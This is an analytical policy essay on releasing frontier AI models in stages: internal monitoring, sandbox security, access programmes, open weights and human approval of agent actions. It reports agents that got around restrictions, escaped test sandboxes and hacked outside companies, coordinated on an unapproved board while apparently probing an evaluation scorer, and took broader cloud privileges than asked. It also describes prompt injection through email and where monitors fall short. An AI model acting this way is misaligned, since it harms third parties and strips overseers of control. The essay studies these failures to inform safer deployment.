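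Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI also let users see more of what the model has done. Users decide whether a paused session should continue, which is a weakness because the person judging the alarm is also waiting for the result.

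To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which had no effect only because it timed out. Whether that was minor depends on what else was running there. The model also didn't always repeat its original misconduct in the replays, so a replay without incident may be weak evidence about the safeguards.

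Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention. It didn't say how many sessions that covered, so outsiders can't use the 3/n rule to work out an upper bound on the failure rate.

This case supports METR's call for internal monitoring more strongly than its call for earlier tests. OpenAI's existing evaluations missed the failures, partly because the company had designed them for models that gave up sooner. The damage stayed small because OpenAI had limited use of the model and was monitoring it.

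### Tests that reached real companies

A developer can also endanger outsiders before its staff start to use a system. In July 2026, OpenAI had agents work on a cyber evaluation in an environment meant to be isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, about a week before OpenAI publicly attributed it to its own agents on 21 July.

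METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had never approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Mowshowitz notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models with access to a shared message board for months and discovered this only after the break-in. The isolation between agents had therefore failed long before their isolation from the outside world did.

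OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities. It paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. Constellation Research lists other changes, including stronger sandboxes, tighter limits on network access, fewer privileges and better logs. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning in long sessions and training runs. The network limits are probably more dependable than this monitoring, because they work regardless of what a model writes, and newer models reveal less in their reasoning.

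Anthropic's disclosure followed on 30 July. The company had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three unnamed outside organisations. Anthropic had meant Claude to attack simulated targets, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that the evaluations dated back to April, so some of the breaches may have gone unnoticed for months. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. By then it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

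Other developers had similar trouble. KTVU reports that Meta's Muse model hacked a company during testing by Irregular, a security firm, after a misconfiguration gave the model internet access. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May. Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. The hacked companies had not agreed to take part in a test and had no chance to prepare.

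### Evidence that a sandbox is closed

A developer that calls an environment a sandbox needs evidence that it is one, just as it needs evidence for its claims about the model. OpenAI's agents got past barriers that the company had expected to hold. In Anthropic's tests, somebody had left the environment connected, so Claude didn't have to break out.

A good record with earlier models is weak evidence that a sandbox is secure against a new one. OpenAI's earlier models read the same contest instructions, but they gave up on the public submission without finding a flaw in the sandbox. Suppose an agent has a constant chance per minute of finding a flaw while it looks, and needs an hour on average. Its chance of finding the flaw within t hours is 1 − e^(−t). An agent that gives up after five minutes succeeds about 8% of the time, while one that keeps looking for ten hours almost always does. A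 developer that had tested only the less persistent agent could easily believe that its sandbox was secure.

The developer should therefore attack the sandbox with agents at least as capable and persistent as the one it plans to test. OpenAI now does something like this continuously with its strongest models. But the strongest attacker is often the new model itself, which the developer can't safely use until it trusts the sandbox. The developer could begin on machines with no network connection, then add the necessary connections one by one and test each.

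A simpler check could catch misconfigurations. Before every run, an ordinary program inside the sandbox would try to reach the internet, and the run would start only if the attempt failed. The developer should also keep its network logs where the agents can't change them, and have a person or a program read them during the run, because a review months later would find a breach too late to stop it.

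This makes METR's advice to test earlier harder to follow. Capability evaluations often run without the usual safeguards, so testing a model before the sandbox is ready also exposes outsiders to it sooner.

### Conditions for staff use

Even with a sound sandbox, a developer needs conditions for releasing a model to its own staff. One is that the model passes a review first. Claude Mythos Preview passed such a review and showed its most concerning behaviours only afterwards, so passing should make a model available to only a few people, with few privileges.

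A developer might first let its safety researchers use the model on separate machines. Engineers could then use it on copies of the code, with a person approving each change before it goes into the real version. The model would get access to the systems that train the next model only in the last step. The developer would need separate evidence to justify each step.

Anthropic has taken some steps of this kind. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, calls the delays to internal and commercial launches "costly" in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the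 release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Even when no customer is waiting, postponing internal use leaves the developer's own staff with a weaker tool.

Once staff have access, they also create pressure to loosen the safeguards. OpenAI made the first version of its new monitor deliberately conservative, and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often. That is reasonable, since people soon stop reading alarms that are nearly always false. But employees who lose time to interruptions can complain directly to the colleagues who set the monitor's threshold, while outsiders who might be harmed by a looser threshold don't know the threshold exists. The developer should at least repeat its tests with planted misconduct after every adjustment.

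### Fourteen days before building a successor

Internal use matters most when the developer uses a model to help build the next one. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, METR thought about 80% of the speed-up probably came from the company's own use of AI. If each new model makes it quicker to build a better one, people will have less time to study each model before its successor arrives. In the extreme case, known as recursive self-improvement, AI systems build their successors without human help.

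Anthropic is trying out a waiting period to slow this down. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt and can begin as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today. Safety researchers may therefore get a head start on the colleagues who build the next model, though it could be short because some of the 14 days may pass before the approval.

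If every new model had to wait 14 days before helping with the next, there could be at most 26 rounds of improvement a year. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would allow four to six. The 14-day rule does little now, while a new model takes 120 days to build. It adds at most 12% to that time, and probably less, since people and older models can carry on with the work. If AI cut the time to 20 days, the same wait could add up to 70%. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

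Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this. Anthropic hasn't said that anyone will verify the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish that record. It also decides for itself which work counts as safety research, and the distinction is hard to make. When OpenAI trained its long-running model to remember instructions, its aim was safety, but a model that remembers instructions better is also more useful for building its successor.

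The criticism is fair, though it doesn't make the wait worthless. Anthropic could answer much of it by logging every use of a new model during the 14 days and letting an outside evaluator inspect the log and judge the doubtful cases. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, which is why he wants a law.

### Keeping the strongest models inside for good

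Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some want to stop training them altogether, according to Daily Sabah, citing an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources.

An internal-only rule has advantages. Strangers couldn't look for jailbreaks, and the developer could withdraw the model without disrupting customers. The public could still benefit from the model's results. OpenAI, for example, has published mathematical proofs that an unreleased model helped to produce. If a model's main danger is misuse by criminals, keeping it inside the company would remove much of the risk, provided nobody stole it.

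An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anthropic earns its money by selling access to models, so it has an interest in saying this, but the evidence supports the claim. OpenAI's long-running model got around its restrictions while only staff could use it.

Permanent secrecy would also concentrate power. A few executives would control abilities that nobody else had, and could use them to build still stronger systems. Stix and colleagues fear that a company could gain power this way without anyone noticing, and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. METR adds that people can't prepare for an ability they don't know about. If they know that a model can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene, for instance, they can be more suspicious of pictures.

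A developer could reduce the secrecy without opening the model to everyone. It could publish what the model can do, let outsiders test it and give vetted organisations access for defensive work. It could also hold the model back for a limited time. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), and has put off the general release of some newer models until it can better detect and prevent misuse. A temporary hold gives the developer time to build particular safeguards, which it would have less reason to build if the hold were permanent.

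Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a model for safety or to keep a commercial advantage. They could tell more easily if the company also showed how it limits its own use of the model. A company that keeps the model from customers but lets it work at full speed on a successor reduces the risk of misuse by outsiders, while the dangers of internal use continue to grow.

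## Opening access to customers and the public in steps

A developer that wants outsiders to use a model, but doesn't yet trust it enough to release it to everyone, can open access in steps. Before starting, it decides which results would lead it to widen access, leave it unchanged or roll it back. It then chooses a first group, limits what the group may do with the model and how much they may use it, and monitors the results. If the results justify wider access, it repeats the process with a larger group.

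Suppose a developer offers a customer-service agent to 50 shops, which together run 10,000 sessions a day. It might set these rules:

- widen access to 500 shops after 30 days if reviewers have checked a large sample of sessions and found no unauthorised refund;
- hold access at 50 shops if the reviewers have fallen behind, or if the agent has done something that nobody can explain;
- reverse access if the agent shows one customer's data to another, even once.

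Without the second rule, the developer will be tempted to treat a lack of complaints as good news, even if nobody has looked.

### What a partial rollout can catch

Suppose the agent has a fault that occurs at random, on average once in 100,000 sessions. By the 3/n rule from the section on behaviour, the fault has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in 300,000 sessions, which the 50 shops would run in 30 days.

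The developer can learn from the fault only if somebody notices it. If people report one occurrence in ten, the developer needs 3 million sessions for a 95% chance of at least one report. On average, the fault will have occurred ten times by the first report. Releasing the agent to everyone at once would not change that average, but the first report would come much sooner.

Starting with a small group mainly limits the damage after the first report of a fault. If a fault occurs once in every 100,000 sessions and the developer needs three days to find the cause and withdraw the agent, a service with 10 million sessions a day will have the fault about 300 more times. With 10,000 sessions a day, there is about a 26% chance that it will happen again. Starting small is therefore most valuable when the developer is slow to respond.

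It also matters whether the harm can be reversed. A shop can correct a wrong refund, but it can't undo a leak of a customer's medical details. Some harm takes time to show. A large customer can run 300,000 sessions in an afternoon, but a security flaw in code the model wrote that day may go unnoticed for months. The developer should therefore set a minimum time for each stage as well as a minimum number of sessions.

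A developer learns little about misuse from a carefully chosen first group of users. Security teams at well-known companies have little reason to look for jailbreaks the way a criminal would, so a month without misuse among them is weak evidence that the safeguards will hold once the public has access.

### From Mythos to Fable

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it went to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

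Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to release models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on an upcoming Claude Opus model that posed less risk. This sensibly addresses the problem with a trusted first group, because strangers can attack the safeguards while a failure would do less harm. However, a classifier that works on the weaker model may not detect attacks that only the stronger one can write.

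On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) lists power, water and healthcare companies among them, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

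One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as the new Claude Mythos 5, which went to the Glasswing partners, but had stricter safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

Anthropic may have settled for cruder safeguards than it wanted. It had said that the difficulty was making them both strong and precise, and with Fable 5 it gave up some precision. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the company was being deliberately conservative and would also block some legitimate security work. When Fable 5 blocked a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, so a false alarm disrupted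 the user's work less than a refusal would have. However, neither of Anthropic's two Glasswing announcements gave a measurable standard for the safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic met its condition in June or relaxed it.

Offering one model as two products deals only with misuse. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%. Most of the scenarios were impossible to solve without escaping, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary work. But Fable 5 presumably shared the tendency, and a filter for dangerous requests does little to stop an agent from overstepping while it carries out a harmless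 request.

In August, Anthropic began giving more people the results of the model's work without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have Mythos 5 scan code they own. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't ask the model to write an attack, and a person has to approve each fix. These limits remove most opportunities to steer the model towards harm. The list can still help an attacker if other organisations run the same code and haven't repaired it.

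### Astra in September

OpenAI expanded access to GPT-6 Astra from a small group to the public much faster. In August, it had slowed the release because of the model's cyber abilities and voluntarily informed the US administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI required its strictest security for any work involving Astra and kept a significant number of training and evaluation jobs paused until it could move them to better-protected systems.

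On 3 September, OpenAI began giving Astra to a limited set of organisations. In its launch announcement, it said ChatGPT subscribers and API customers would get access over the coming days. It kept the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

A few days allow a great many sessions but are too short for slow harms to appear, so OpenAI had to rely mostly on tests it had run before the launch. In its first stage, in April, Anthropic kept the whole model from the public, so a jailbreak was useless to anyone without access. OpenAI's first stage, in September, gave the public access to Astra, and as with Fable in June, only safeguards kept ordinary subscribers from using the model's most dangerous abilities. This approach benefits the public sooner, but one reusable jailbreak could open those abilities to anyone with an account.

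### What Anthropic paused in November

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, disclosed several delays in an essay published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including a pause in the general release of new frontier models until the company improves its misuse classifiers. Amodei explained that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

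Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, whose classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing. The company said the new classifiers were just as robust. That can be consistent with the pause, because the same classifiers may be good enough for one model but not for a stronger one. If each successful attack with the new model would do three times as much harm, the classifiers would have to let through a third as many to keep the expected harm the same. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei doesn't give a figure for the standard, so outsiders won't be able to check whether the classifiers meet it when the pause ends.

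Anthropic also announced a six-week delay in pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model, moving the start from November to January. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. By contrast, Anthropic paused releases because it found a weakness in its classifiers, and it is keeping finished models from the public until the classifiers improve.

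Some press reports merge the two. Johnson writes that Anthropic is delaying the public release of its latest model, giving researchers six more weeks to work on safeguards. The headline of Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) also suggests a single pause, while Scripps News treats the two separately. Anthropic did not promise that its next public model would arrive six weeks late, though someone who read only the merged version might expect that.

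### The case for letting defenders in first

Early access to a dangerous model can make the later public release safer if the first users repair flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Software companies would want to know about such flaws before criminals do.

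Suppose defenders need 60 days to find and repair a flaw, and attackers need 10 to find and exploit it. If both get the model on the same day, attackers can exploit the flaw for 50 days before it is repaired. Giving defenders the model 50 days earlier prevents this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, concluded that the restriction was justified.

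The head start lasts only until other developers release similar models. Anthropic expected in June that many competitors would have such models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The head start also helps only to the extent that people repair flaws in that time. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic reported that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and repairing them. A developer should therefore judge whether defenders have had long enough by counting the repairs that have reached users. The argument for a head start is weaker in biology, because nobody can distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software update.

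### Who counts as a trusted user

Anthropic chose partners for Project Glasswing largely by how much damage an attack on them could do. It estimated that for most of those added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The partners also had to meet security requirements, because anyone who breaks into a partner's account can also use the model.

Other users can apply through a scheme described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The scheme has had three tiers since October, and approved users at each tier face fewer blocks than the public.

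| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and confirming flaws | Authorised attacks to test systems, and building the tools for them | Authorised attacks to test critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
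| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work, and those who want to carry out test attacks must provide further proof. A small testing firm, for example, must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates and show evidence of recent work for a client. For the highest tier, Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

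Anthropic can use an identity check to exclude someone who has misused the model, but a person with a genuine passport can still lie about what they want it for. Certificates are harder to fake, but they are better evidence of skill than of good intentions. Applicants also confirm some of the security controls themselves, such as background checks on their staff. Anthropic therefore needs to keep watching for misuse after approval. It generally requires members to let it retain their data for this purpose, and it forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data.

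Early access can also give companies a commercial advantage. Axios reports that organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview, and calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI similarly offered a less restricted version of GPT-5.5 to security researchers it had vetted.

Small firms could apply to an earlier version of the Cyber Verification Program from April. But the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) described the first cohort as tiny and named three companies that had joined by late May. The programme covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models until October. A small security firm outside Glasswing could therefore wait six months longer than Apple or Microsoft for direct access to a Mythos model.

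Starting with large software makers makes sense because one repair to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs it. The case is weaker for launch partners such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. Their customers get better protection, but smaller competitors lose ground for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the choice, since partners pay for the model once their credits run out. It has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. If that body also chose the early users, it would resemble the "staged release board" proposed in 2021.

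### Taking access away

A developer that hosts its model can retreat without shutting down the whole service, for example by removing a tool or returning to an earlier model. It will retreat more readily if it has prepared a way to do so that causes little disruption. Fable 5.2 already passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. If Anthropic had to block a whole subject overnight, its customers could still get answers, though from a weaker model.

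Some reversals can happen automatically. In the two higher tiers of the Cyber Verification Program, an organisation that exceeds its user limit for Anthropic's developer console loses the special access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. With a rule like this, employees don't have to confront an important customer. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that violates its policies.

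Withdrawal is hard on customers who have done nothing wrong. A shop that loses its agent can go back to human staff only if it still employs enough of them, and a security team may lose its best tool during an attack. A replacement model may behave differently, so customers have to test it before they can rely on it. Government orders can cause such losses, as can a developer's own tests. Goldstein (2026) recounts in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models.

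Withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive as more customers depend on it. It may be easy after the first stage but very disruptive after the fourth, which is another reason to stay longer in the early stages. Switching off the service also can't recall leaked data or code that customers have already shipped, and other companies may have trained their own models on the withdrawn model's answers, a practice called distillation.

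### Open weights and the case for them

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw access by closing accounts or switching off a service. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its V3.2 model in December 2025 and claimed that the model came close to the best American ones. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the system card doesn't mention safety tests, though DeepSeek may have run some without publishing them.

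Transformer thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, and had seen few concrete examples of serious harm from DeepSeek's models. It objected that a model will be dangerous at some point, and a developer has to find that out before publishing the weights. For example, people discovered only after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and removing the model did not stop copies from circulating widely.

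The case for openness is stronger than this example suggests. Anthropic believes hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced cyber tools, and with open weights none would have to apply to an American company for access. They could keep confidential data on their own machines. No developer or government could switch off their copies, which would have mattered to Anthropic's foreign customers in June. Researchers can also examine the model's internal workings and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. Openness also spreads power, as Solaiman argued.

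These advantages should usually be decisive for models that can't do serious damage, which is most of them. They may also be decisive when an equally capable model is already free to download, since one more would add little danger. For a model that would be the first of its kind, the developer has to consider everything people might do with it for as long as copies exist.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still proceed in steps by hosting the model for some months first. The hosted period would reveal ordinary faults and give defenders time to prepare. It would reveal little about how people might misuse the published model, however, because anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards. Before publishing, the developer should remove them itself, train the model further on harmful tasks, and decide whether it would accept anyone having the resulting model. If not,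 it can keep the model as a hosted service or publish a weaker one.

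## Granting system privileges: what customers and users decide

A firm that links a released model to its email, or an employee who lets the model run commands, makes a second release decision for one workplace. The developer's test results help, but the developer doesn't know what is in the firm's files or which systems the firm's passwords give access to.

### A ladder for one assistant

Suppose a firm wants an assistant to work with its email and its code. It could grant the powers in six steps.

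| Step | Worst plausible error | Can the firm undo it? | Evidence to ask for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Read** email and code, and answer questions | It shows an employee a colleague's confidential messages | No | A test with planted confidential files |
| **Draft** emails and code for a person to use | An employee sends a customer the wrong price, or adopts code with a security flaw | Partly, since code is easier to correct than a promise | The error rate on a sample of the firm's own past work |
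| **Act after approval** | A tired employee approves a command that deletes a project | Yes, if the backups work | The share of planted harmful requests that employees catch on a normal day |
| **Act within limits**, such as answering routine enquiries without asking | It gives hundreds of customers the same wrong answer | Only by sending corrections | Failed attempts to get past the limits, and a low error rate at the previous step |
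| **Hold standing credentials**, meaning passwords or keys that keep working between tasks | An outsider tricks it into copying the customer database | The firm can cancel the key but can't recall the data | A list of everything each key opens, and a drill in which the firm cancels one |
| **Run unattended**, for example overnight | It deletes live data and the backups before anyone looks | Perhaps not | A long record with the same powers on the same work, an alarm that reaches someone, and a successful restore from a backup the assistant can't touch |

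The steps apply to each power separately, so the firm might let the assistant change a test copy of the code without asking, but let it only draft emails, not send them.

Even reading carries some risk, because an assistant can mistake the text it reads for instructions. An outsider can send the firm an email that tells the assistant to collect confidential files, a trick called prompt injection. This achieves little if the assistant can only answer its own user, but if it can also send email, the files may leave the firm. Because a new privilege can make an existing one more dangerous, the firm should review all of the assistant's privileges together each time it adds one.

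Developers can test for this, as Anthropic did when it hired Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks, ten times each, on coding agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, while an automated check was on. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own automated review. Ten tries at the same attack are hardly independent, so it is safer to count 72 observations rather than 720. By the 3/n rule, attacks of this kind could then still succeed against the Claude models about 4% of the time.

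### Least privilege and levels of autonomy

The standard rule for granting privileges is least privilege, under which a system gets only the powers its current task requires and loses them when the task ends. An assistant that prepares a monthly report on invoices needs access to the invoices but not the payroll, for perhaps an hour a month.

Least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs, limits the damage whether the cause is a misread instruction, a malicious email or a stolen key. A firm can apply it without knowing how often the model misbehaves, which behavioural tests can't measure very precisely. But it takes time to work out what each task needs, and an agent with too little access can't do the work. Broad access is easier, for agents as well as people. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full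 administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check caught the mismatch.

Software practitioners mostly prefer to limit what agents can access. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 of them in *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Most would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrator rights (56.1%).

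Least privilege concerns what an agent can reach. How often it has to involve a person is a separate setting. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call the first agency and the second autonomy. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has little agency and a lot of autonomy. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role:

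- operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request;
- collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time;
- consultant: the agent leads, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences;
- approver: the agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs a consequential action signed off;
- observer: the agent works alone, and the user can only watch it or switch it off.

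Scales of this kind go back to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice and doesn't have to rise with capability. Even a very capable agent can be designed to consult its user before every action. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which companies can use to classify agents they build, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

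Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent will operate, given its tools and surroundings. A new tool would require a new certificate. To find the level, testers would first have the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then add increasing help from a user until it succeeded often enough. But this test measures how much help the agent needs to finish its work, which can differ from how much supervision it needs to be safe. For example, an agent that finished every task alone by taking forbidden shortcuts would get the highest rating.

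A certificate also can't control how someone uses the agent. A user who approves every request is in effect only observing, even if the agent was designed for users who act as approvers and its settings haven't changed.

### How many harmful requests get past a person

Suppose the firm's assistant asks employees for approval 100 times a day, 250 days a year, for a total of 25,000 requests. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, employees will see 25 harmful requests a year. If they catch 60% of these, they stop 15 and let 10 through. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a lost draft, but not if it is a leak of customer data.

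An independent experiment produced a result close to the 60% figure. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked the overreaching ones 59.6% of the time.

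This is an imperfect measure of vigilance, because some participants may have noticed that an action went beyond the task and liked it anyway. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, for example. It was also easier for participants to stay attentive than it would be for the firm's employees, because over a third of the actions went too far and the session took about 11 minutes. The employees would see one harmful request every two weeks.

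In a test closer to office conditions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The firm's employees would reach 50 requests by lunchtime. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. The table applies these rates to the firm's 25 harmful requests.

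| Reviewer | Share caught | Harmful actions that pass in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, as assumed above | 60% | 10 |
| Anthropic's testers, on average | 13.6% | about 22 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | about 5% | about 24 |
| Anthropic's automated check | 89% | about 3 |

Using both the automated check and the testers would hardly help. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so together they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

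Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in them. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and people are probably more careful with their own files. Among flagged sessions from real users, Anthropic found serious harm that nobody had explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The table also leaves out false alarms. If the check wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests, it would interrupt legitimate work about 250 times a year.

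I think the experiment is still good evidence that a person who clicks through dozens of technical requests is a weak safeguard. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and doesn't claim its check can replace people everywhere.

### What users do in practice

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove they are careless, because if only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Their response to plans is more informative, since they reject 39% of those Claude presents for approval. People seem to engage much more with a plan they can understand than with a single command.

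Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is probably part of the explanation. But users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), and these reasons mostly concern the quality of the work. Watching also can't prevent actions that finish before a user can interrupt them, such as a deletion that takes a second.

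Some users turn off permission checks entirely. According to Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions start this way. About half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line have also written rules that let some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything.

Users describe themselves a little more favorably. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

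Unclear requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to the trouble in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request was uninformative. For instance, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

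Users could instead write rules in advance, in plain language. A second group in Yan's experiment did this, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked about 40% of excessive actions, roughly 20 percentage points fewer than people who reviewed each action individually. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when the agent asked. Yan can't say why they were more lenient. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger.

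It is better to ask people less often and about more important things. Anthropic's February study estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its API looked irreversible. If the same were true of the firm's assistant, about 200 of its 25,000 requests a year would be irreversible, or fewer than one per working day. An employee can read that many carefully. Software could let the rest go ahead within fixed limits and keep a way to undo them. However, the 0.8% is Claude's own estimate from single actions, and the share would be much higher at a firm whose assistant mostly writes to customers.

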